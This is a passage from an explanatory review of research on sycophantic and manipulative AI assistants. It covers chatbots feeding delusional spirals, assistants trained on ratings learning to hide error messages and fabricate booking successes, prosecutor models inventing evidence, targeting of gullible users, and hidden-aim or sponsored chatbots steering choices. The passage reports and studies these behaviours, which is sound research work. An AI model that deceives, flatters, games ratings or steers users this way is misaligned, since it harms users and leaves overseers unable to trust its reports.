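Mathematicians call the general result Ville's inequality. In this setting it gives:

P(ever reaching confidence c in a falsehood) ≤ starting odds of the falsehood × (1 − c) ÷ c

The limit holds however long the conversation lasts and however the bot chooses its messages. A user who initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of danger has odds of 1 to 9, and her limit is 1/891, or about 0.1 per cent.

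For an informed user, "on average" means across all values of π, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The rate can be above 1/99 for some values if it is lower for others. The published results fit this. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* reports that the axis of the study's chart runs to 1.5 per cent for informed users and to 60 per cent for naive ones.

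Chance accounts for much of that 1 per cent. Even if a user knows the bot is impartial, an unlucky run of facts would eventually make her 99 per cent confident in the falsehood with probability (2/3)¹², or about 0.77 per cent. Averaged over π, flattery can add at most a quarter of a percentage point to this. Chandra and colleagues are right that flattery raises the rate for informed users, and they note that a small increase affects many people when a billion use chatbots. But "vulnerable" is a strong word for a risk not much larger than that of reading honest news. The greater harm to informed users is that a heavily flattering, fabricating bot leaves them only about 50 per cent confident that a safe vaccine is safe.

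Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. But the judge in that example convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent, and one who required 99 per cent would convict very few innocent defendants.

The limit doesn't protect naive users, because their model of the bot is wrong. A naive user who feels 99 per cent sure may be right much less often than that. With a fabricating bot that always flatters, half of naive users end up convinced of the falsehood. Naive users apply Bayes' rule perfectly, but they start by giving flattery a probability of zero, so they never come to suspect it, however often the bot agrees with them.

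Many real users are somewhere between the two. If a user assigns probability w to having the kind of bot she actually has, her risk is at most 1/(99w). With w = 0.1, the limit is about 10 per cent, but as w approaches zero, the formula no longer limits her risk. A warning about flattery therefore helps a user only to the extent that she believes it applies to her own chatbot. Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. In other research that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed the flattery trusted the chatbot less, while others welcomed it.

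Telling users about an adviser's motives can even backfire. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, studies a seller who discloses information about products to steer buyers towards the more profitable ones. If buyers know which products those are, steering no longer works, and the seller may disclose less, which can leave buyers worse off than if they hadn't known.

### People guessing a rule

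*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses a similar conversation, in which the user states a hypothesis and the chatbot gives an example that would be typical if the hypothesis were true. If she picks each hypothesis with a probability equal to her belief in it, the examples are like those she would see if the true hypothesis had been drawn at random according to her own beliefs. They teach her nothing about the real world, but she takes them as evidence. Suppose many users each give a hypothesis a 30 per cent chance. In long enough conversations, about 30 per cent of them become nearly certain that it is true and the rest nearly certain that it is false, while the average belief stays at 30 per cent.

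The researchers tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1, using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and guessed the rule behind them. The chatbot then showed them more sequences, and in each of three rounds they stated a guess and how confident they were in it. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In one group, the researchers told the chatbot to show sequences that fitted both the rule and the person's guess, such as 8-10-12, so every example was true and also flattered the person.

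| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to praise participants, found the rule 11.8 per cent of the time.

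The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. The comparison with random sequences is the most convincing, because discovery differed by nearly 24 points. The 5.7-point difference between confirming and contradicting sequences could have been due to chance. In the random group, 16.1 per cent of people left before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group, so the confidence figures are less reliable than the discovery figures. Participants had little at stake and knew they were looking for a hidden rule. Someone who brings her own theory to a chatbot may have less reason to look for counterexamples.

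### Chat logs from people who spiralled

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence from real cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had reported, or whose families had reported, psychological harm from using chatbots. They found these people through a survey, the Human Line Project and journalists. One of the 19 died by suicide. About half of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half included discussions of whether AI is sentient.

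The researchers read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, it matched the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time. Its agreement with them, corrected for chance, was 0.57, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 among the raters. Some codes were much less reliable, and the model's agreement with people was only 0.08 on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

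By this coding, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of their own messages and attributed great importance to the user or her ideas in 37.5 per cent. The researchers give two figures for the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy, one above 70 per cent and the other above 80 per cent. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, after which the chatbots discouraged self-harm 56.4 per cent of the time and encouraged or facilitated it 9.9 per cent of the time. The researchers also give two figures, 17 and 33 per cent, for how often chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence after users expressed violent thoughts.

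The logs are consistent with the idea that flattery reinforces delusions, but they can't establish it. Everyone in the sample had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no delusions. The study therefore can't show how common spirals are, or whether these chatbots flattered their users more than they flatter other users. Apart from claims of great importance, the most common sign of sycophancy was a summary of what the user had just said. These summaries appeared in 36.3 per cent of chatbot messages, but chatbots also write them in many harmless conversations. To find out whether flattery causes spirals, researchers would need logs from similar users who came to no harm, or an experiment.

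The direction of cause is also unclear. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already attached to a chatbot may also write more messages and more romantic ones. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's with a statistical model of chat logs from people with delusional thinking. A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which influence came mainly from the user. Over time, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The simulated bot of Chandra and colleagues lacks this influence because it responds only to the user's latest opinion.

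The logs also don't show how much harm selected truths can do. A chatbot that claims to be sentient, or tells a user that her idea will make billions, is closer to the fabricating bot than to the factual one. Four fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes a benchmark that found GPT-5 much less sycophantic in simulated conversations. Moore and colleagues saw sycophancy and delusions with GPT-5 as well, but had too little data to compare the two models. If newer chatbots fabricate less but still try to please, the factual bot will become more relevant.

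### Competing on signs of trustworthiness

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that AI firms earn money from use and can increase it more cheaply with signs of trustworthiness, such as fluent and confident answers, than with evidence that users can check. A wrong answer can be just as fluent as a right one, so the user has to do the checking. These signs could prevent the unraveling that might otherwise solve this problem among companies, in which the firm with the least flattering chatbot publishes proof of it, the next best follows, and users assume the worst about any firm that stays silent.

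Suppose a firm earns 1 from each user who accepts its answer, and adding checkable evidence costs it 0.3 per answer. With evidence, every user accepts the answer and the firm earns 0.7 from each. A confident answer without evidence earns the firm 1, but only from users who don't check. Providing evidence is therefore more profitable only if more than 30 per cent of users check. Hila's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure how many do. But the flattered participants in Batista and Griffiths's experiment became more confident while learning little, so users' satisfaction is probably a poor guide to whether an answer deserved their trust.

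Hila suggests that users ask for evidence and for a record of where each claim came from. This would help against the fabricating bot, but the factual bot could supply a genuine source for every claim and still leave out other facts. A user would learn more from knowing how often the bot volunteers evidence against its users' opinions. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market lacks credible signals of this general kind and that independent certification could supply them. If an outside body measured how often each chatbot volunteers such evidence, the firm with the best figure would have a reason to publish it, and users could start to distrust firms that didn't publish theirs.

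## Assistants trained on users' approval

In the delusional-spiral model, the bot flattered users because the researchers programmed it to. Real chatbots can learn to flatter users through training on people's ratings. In that training, the person who rates an answer is a receiver and her rating is the assistant's payoff, so accuracy increases the payoff only when it improves the rating.

How much harm training on users' approval does depends on what the rater knows. Suppose an assistant picks the cheaper health plan 70 per cent of the time. The user rates its advice months before the bills arrive, and her probability of giving a thumbs-up equals the probability she assigns to the pick being correct. If she knows the assistant's record, she gives a thumbs-up with probability 0.7 however confident it sounds, so only better advice can raise its ratings. If she takes confident answers at face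 value, an assistant that always sounds certain gets a thumbs-up every time, and better advice can't raise its ratings.

Developers no longer rely on ratings alone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they often also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications, but human feedback still plays a central role. Most of that feedback reflects what people prefer in the short term.

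### A rater who sees only the log

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed what an assistant learns from ratings when the rater sees only part of the outcome. In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, but the rater sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 to her, CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt to install it subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages so that a failed attempt doesn't show in the log. She minds this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5.

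If the log mentions only the drivers, she can't tell whether the assistant stopped there, which is worth 1, or tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Call the probability she gives to a hidden failure her suspicion. At a suspicion of 0.5, she values this log at −2. A log that shows the error is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so she rates a hidden failure above a visible one. If the installation works half the time, the assistant's options compare as follows:

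| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True value | Apparent value, suspicion 0.5 | Apparent value, suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Training on the rater's approval favours the policy with the highest apparent value, so the assistant learns to hide errors if her suspicion is below 5/6. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant makes the rater overestimate its results more than the best policy would, and so looks better to her. An assistant that shared her payoff would show the errors.

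A very suspicious rater causes a different problem. If the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But at a suspicion of 0.9, the rater values the resulting log at −4.4, while an open attempt is worth −2.5 and she values it correctly. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because it shows her that the assistant is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the assistant gives up real value to stop the rater from underestimating it.

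Both faults can appear in the same task. In another of their examples, the assistant installs a Python package, and the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. Suppose success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and each is equally likely. A normal installation is then worth 2 on average. If the rater gives success a probability of 0.9 when the log is empty, skipping the installation looks worth 4.5 to her, so the assistant learns to do nothing. If she gives it a probability of only 0.1, the assistant learns to print a long report that she doesn't want to read.

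Suppose that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise. Training selects the policy that looks best to her. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy is not one of the truly best, and a truly best policy doesn't look best to her, then the selected policy must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof allows the rater's beliefs to be wrong. A rater who knew that the assistant always tried CUDA and hid its errors would infer a failure from a log that showed only the drivers. She would value hiding errors at 3, its true value, and training would favour showing them. Deceptive inflation therefore occurs only if the rater is at least partly naive, and a rater whose level of suspicion stays the same while training changes the assistant will become more naive.

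A developer could try to correct for what the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulations by giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs. The assistant found the best policy in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no number of ratings could show how the rater valued the two cases separately. With real people, a developer would also have to find out what each rater believes.

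### Raters with a few minutes to check

A rater may also miss part of the outcome because she has no time to look at it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on ratings. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

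| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward learned from judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The first model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The second wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests the students thought to write but failed the full set.

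Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the story results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each story to about a tenth of the average story length. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model, which stood in for human raters, received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

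They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the tests with people. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so missing text doesn't fully explain the original pattern. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, since its code cut off about a third of the task descriptions. It also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

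In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, the original researchers say that many developers cut long texts, and that people with little time can't check a long document either. The second point is a fair defence of using a reward model without access to the story, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer. The experiment is a good illustration of the condition that Lang and colleagues describe, in the extreme case where the reward can't depend on the truth at all, but it provides little evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people.

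Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They think the danger is clearer when users give the ratings than when paid raters do.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

One reason is that a chatbot knows something about the user who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of travelling. This behaviour repeats the earlier example of the hidden error message and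 closely matches deceptive inflation.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Some users, whom the researchers call gameable, gave high ratings to answers that encouraged the harmful plan, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the others sound advice.

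Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice and 2% prefer encouragement, and each user gives 1 for the kind of answer she prefers and −1 for the other kind. A chatbot that couldn't tell users apart would average 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 with sound advice and −0.96 with encouragement, so it would always give sound advice. If it can tell them apart, it gets 1 from everyone by giving each user the kind she prefers. The number of gameable users affects how soon the chatbot learns to do this, but not whether doing it raises the average rating.

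But with these payoffs, the chatbot should encourage a user only if she is more likely than not to be gameable. Gameable users start at odds of 1 to 49, so to justify encouragement, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. In the experiment, clues were easy to find, because the chatbot saw background notes that usually implied either that a user was gullible or that she made her own decisions. It also targeted users when the notes did not mention gullibility. Real users reveal whether they are gameable more slowly, though an assistant that remembers past conversations has more time to find out.

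Tailored messages can help a wary user, but these simulated users rated each answer by a fixed rule that didn't take the chatbot's aims into account. The researchers wrote that rule, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such advice.

Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to remove or detect. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but discouraged more users from making them. Adding standard safety examples, up to three quarters of the data, improved the therapy chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to stop it from encouraging harm. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

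### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

A later experiment rewarded a model directly for what its reader believed. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models play the prosecutor in 1,221 trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor received a numbered list of the evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, which gave a probability of guilt after each turn. The reward was:

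reward = final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt + 0.1 × score for correct format

The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward didn't depend on whether its claims were true. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen3-14B later showed a similar pattern. Wei and colleagues trained the models on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100.

With a stubborn juror who began at a 10 per cent probability of guilt, 100 steps of training increased the average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. The number of invented facts rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, for example, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub.

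Wei and colleagues listed 42 persuasion tactics and classed 11 as misaligned. Four of these distort the facts, and seven put improper pressure on the juror, for example by telling it what probability to report. A language model recorded which tactics appeared in each prosecutor's arguments. It also listed every person, object, document, date or number in the arguments that wasn't in the evidence. People who checked 30 trials agreed with 95 per cent of its judgements. By this count, training increased the number of different misaligned tactics per trial by more than a quarter.

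The paper takes its terms from Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion model, but its experiment fits that model only loosely. In the model, users who are harder to convince get more honest reports. In the experiment, the prosecutor invented evidence in nearly every trial with a stubborn juror, compared with 73 per cent of trials with a neutral one. The prosecutor had not committed to any rule, and the juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might hold back evidence but that whatever it revealed was true. The juror therefore reasoned as if in a disclosure game, although the prosecutor could forge evidence. The prosecutor has a reason to invent facts when a juror doubts its arguments but never its facts.

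### Why good instructions wore off

Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the prosecutor definitions of all 42 tactics and forbidding the 11 misaligned ones. Before any training for belief change, this reduced misaligned tactics by 6 per cent in the 4B model and 14 per cent in the 8B model. They also fine-tuned the models on 614 clean examples, written either by the model itself or by GPT-5.4-mini, which brought the reduction to between 16 and 45 per cent. But once training for belief change began, the models soon returned to misaligned tactics, though those fine-tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's examples used somewhat fewer of them.

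Instructions and examples change how a model behaves at the start of training, but not what the reward favours. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror's belief and false information were among the tactics most closely associated with large changes in belief. Whenever the prosecutor used one of these tactics and it worked, training made that tactic more likely. Logical argument was also associated with large changes, but the reward did not favour it over these tactics. In some cases the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that a tactic was forbidden, but used it in its argument anyway.

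Some of the invented claims may have been mistakes rather than lies. When the researchers asked the models whether these claims were true, models with more training accepted more of them, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting invented claims, but they used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

It worked better to subtract 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic that the judging model found. A tactic then increased the reward only if it raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3. After 200 steps, the models with instructions alone used 57 per cent (4B) and 55 per cent (8B) fewer misaligned tactics. With GPT-5.4-mini's examples as well, the reductions were 72 per cent (4B) and 61 per cent (8B).

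The models gained less persuasive power as a result. With instructions and the penalty, the change in belief grew by only 27 and 26 per cent during training, compared with 76 and 132 per cent for models with the ordinary prompt and no penalty. When the examples were added, it grew by 31 and 49 per cent. Wei and colleagues recommend combining the instructions, clean examples and penalty, which gave the small models a balance of persuasion and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

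Most of the improvement came from less pressure on the juror, while distortion of the facts was harder to remove. One reason may be that the penalty counts each tactic once per trial, so a prosecutor that has already invented one fact gets no further penalty for inventing five more. The method also depends on a judge that can compare every claim with a complete list of the evidence. This list gives the training process the information that the rater lacked in the example with the log, but few chatbot conversations come with one.

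### Changing what the user wants

An assistant can also raise its ratings by making the user easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. She would end up eating badly and truly satisfied, although that outcome would have horrified her at the start.

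In their numerical example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob or leave him alone. At first, he rates being shown them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100. If being left alone is worth 0, then over T rounds the assistant's total for always showing them is:

−100 + 100 × (T − 1) = 100 × (T − 2)

This is positive for any conversation longer than two rounds, so an assistant that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

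Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, but the same rule would fail someone who already believed conspiracy theories when training began, since the assistant would keep showing that person more of them. It would also reinforce unhealthy habits of thought that a therapy chatbot's user might otherwise have questioned. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the assistant's best option. The payoffs alone don't determine which influence is acceptable, because the same payoffs could describe an assistant that helps someone acquire a taste they are glad to have.

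The three economic models don't cover this incentive, because in them messages can change what the receiver believes but not what she wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' guarantee for learning in assistance games doesn't cover it either.

Experiments have tested it only indirectly. The closest test is another setting in the study by Williams and colleagues, where simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to encourage users and leave out the risks. As with Bob, early influence brought better ratings later. But these conversations lasted only two turns, the researchers call the set-up unrealistic, and the users' good mood is not a lasting change in what they want. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where the incentive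 should be stronger, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalised assistants could gradually move users towards commercially or politically useful preferences while appearing to serve their wishes. It calls this "preference laundering" and argues that it could happen, but does not test the claim. A test would have to follow real users for months and compare their preferences with those of similar people who had used a differently trained assistant.

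### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case from a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

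The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

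OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. However, the trial measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on ratings. If the model had learned to win approval without giving better answers, this would have looked like an improvement in the trial.

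The case fits the general condition that training on approval favours whatever wins approval, including flattery. It fits deceptive inflation less well, because users saw each full answer and no hidden error misled them. Many may have enjoyed the praise, or not yet felt the effects of the advice. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for each, so its account can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The account also doesn't show that the model targeted particular users or changed what they wanted.

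OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when trials with users look good.

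## Assistants with a hidden aim in experiments with people

Most of the models so far assume that the user knows what the assistant gains from her choices. Real users often have to guess, and they can be misled even when their guess is sensible. In the Bronze and Gold example, a user should follow a recommendation of Gold as long as she thinks fewer than two thirds of assistants earn commission.

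If an experimenter gave every such user a commissioned assistant, 60 per cent of them would buy the wrong plan, even though they had all reasoned correctly. Experiments that give assistants a hidden aim therefore measure how far an assistant can steer someone who doesn't expect it. They don't show whether people trust chatbots too much, because that depends on how many chatbots have such aims.

### Points for a harmful choice

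Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants built on GPT-4o. The first had instructions to give unbiased help. The second had instructions to pursue a hidden aim. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt and urgency.

Each participant worked through three scenarios, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario included an imaginary user's request and four options, one that suited this user and three that would harm her. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that didn't exist, one over her budget, and one that was cheap to buy but needed an expensive subscription. An assistant with a hidden aim scored 100 points for steering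 the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and 0 for the best option. A user who knew about this scoring would have ignored its recommendations.

Participants rated each option from 1 to 10, talked with the assistant for about ten turns and rated the options again. The researchers treated the highest-rated option as the participant's choice.

| Change of choice | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
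|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases: 35.8 per cent with the neutral assistant and 62.3 per cent with the hidden aim. In both sets of figures, the hidden aim added at least 26 percentage points. The harmful changes include switches from one harmful option to another, so not everyone in those rows gave up a good choice.

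The list of tactics did not lead more people to switch, probably because GPT-4o could already persuade without it. But it made participants more likely to suspect the assistant. In comments on the purchase scenarios, 28.9 per cent of participants whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 per cent of those whose assistant had only the aim. For emotional problems, the figures were 9.7 and 8.1 per cent. The researchers hadn't asked about motives directly, so more people may have had doubts. Even so, at least three quarters of participants in every group found their assistant helpful.

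Participants chose for an imaginary user and lost nothing by choosing badly. People spending their own money might check an assistant's claims more carefully.

### What an assistant gains from a personal profile

All three of these assistants had the participant's answers to a short personality test, and those with a hidden aim were also told to consider the weaknesses that go with each trait. Because the neutral assistant had the same answers, the experiment can't show how much the personal information added to the steering.

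In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) varied personal information separately from the assistant's aim. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. The assistant had a hidden aim that was harmful to the user, a hidden aim that was good for her, or no hidden aim. In each case, it either had a profile of the user, with details such as her personality, values and income, or had none. In the four of the six conditions with a hidden aim, the assistant also had a few manipulation tactics.

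Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. Someone who asked about investing, for example, rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts movement in both directions and includes the conditions with no hidden aim. Harmful aims doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief, which is a better measure of steering. If 30 per cent of people would have moved that way without a harmful aim, doubling the odds would raise the share to 46 per cent.

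An assistant could use a profile to predict which message would influence a particular user most. Shen and colleagues tested something close to this by giving four language models the finished conversations and asking them to predict each participant's final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the profile noticeably helped only DeepSeek-V3.1, whose correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.42.

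These correlations make the predictions look better than they were. The best model, GPT-4o, missed the final rating by 14.3 points on average. Predicting that nobody would change their mind would have given an average error of 15.7 points, and two of the four models did worse than that when they weren't given the profile. A manipulative assistant would also have to make its prediction before the conversation, when it had less information.

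Other evidence on personalisation is mixed. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research on political messages in which tailored messages were sometimes more effective than generic ones and sometimes not. So an assistant with a hidden aim can clearly steer people, but it is less clear that knowing who they are makes it much more effective.

The researchers also tested existing tools for detecting manipulation, and all but one of the scores were unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. The exception, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. A company that monitored its chatbot for manipulative wording could therefore miss the conversations that changed users' minds most.

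### Choosing a book from a sponsored assistant

Advertising can be a more ordinary reason for an assistant to steer people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored.

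Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the share of named books that were sponsored, counting people who noticed no bias as zero.

| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
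| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing a sponsored book first had little effect, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large one, and the five models were about equally persuasive. Only 22.3 per cent of people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias. This fell to 14.6 per cent when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, but it then sold fewer sponsored books.

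The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored book, described it in 67 more words on average and raised doubts about the others. Sponsored books sold best in conversations where the chatbot criticized the alternatives or said little about them. Chatbots also tended to succeed more when they tailored the pitch to the reader, but they chose when to do this, so the readers who gave them more information to use may have been easier to persuade anyway.

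The effect of the labels is hard to reconcile with theory. Because sponsorship was random, the chatbot's enthusiasm for a labelled book was no evidence of its quality, and a reader who ignored it would have picked that book about 20 per cent of the time. Readers picked it 55.5 per cent of the time, and the difference from the unlabelled version could have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. Another reason may be that a label gives readers reason to discount the praise for one book but doesn't provide the information the chatbot left out about the other four.

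The experiment is stronger evidence of steering than of harm, since sponsored books were on average as good as the others. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of their book, between 61 and 70 per cent took the dollar in every condition. People steered by the chatbot kept their books about as often as the rest, which the researchers interpret as real conviction. But because most people took the dollar, the result also shows that most participants cared little about which book they got. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had used a persuading chatbot.

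### When the sponsored product costs more

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues tested, without human buyers, what language models do when a sponsor's interests conflict with the user's. According to the marketing site Goodie, the models had a mild instruction to favour the sponsor and chose between two flights, with the sponsored one costing almost twice as much. Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 28 per cent of the time. The research-summary site WisPaper (2026) reports that the models concealed the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average.

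*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words), removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. A table makes it harder to leave out a price, so the user gets something closer to full disclosure. The request did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. It also helps only users who think to make it, and few of the people choosing books suspected anything.

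### Which tactics people notice

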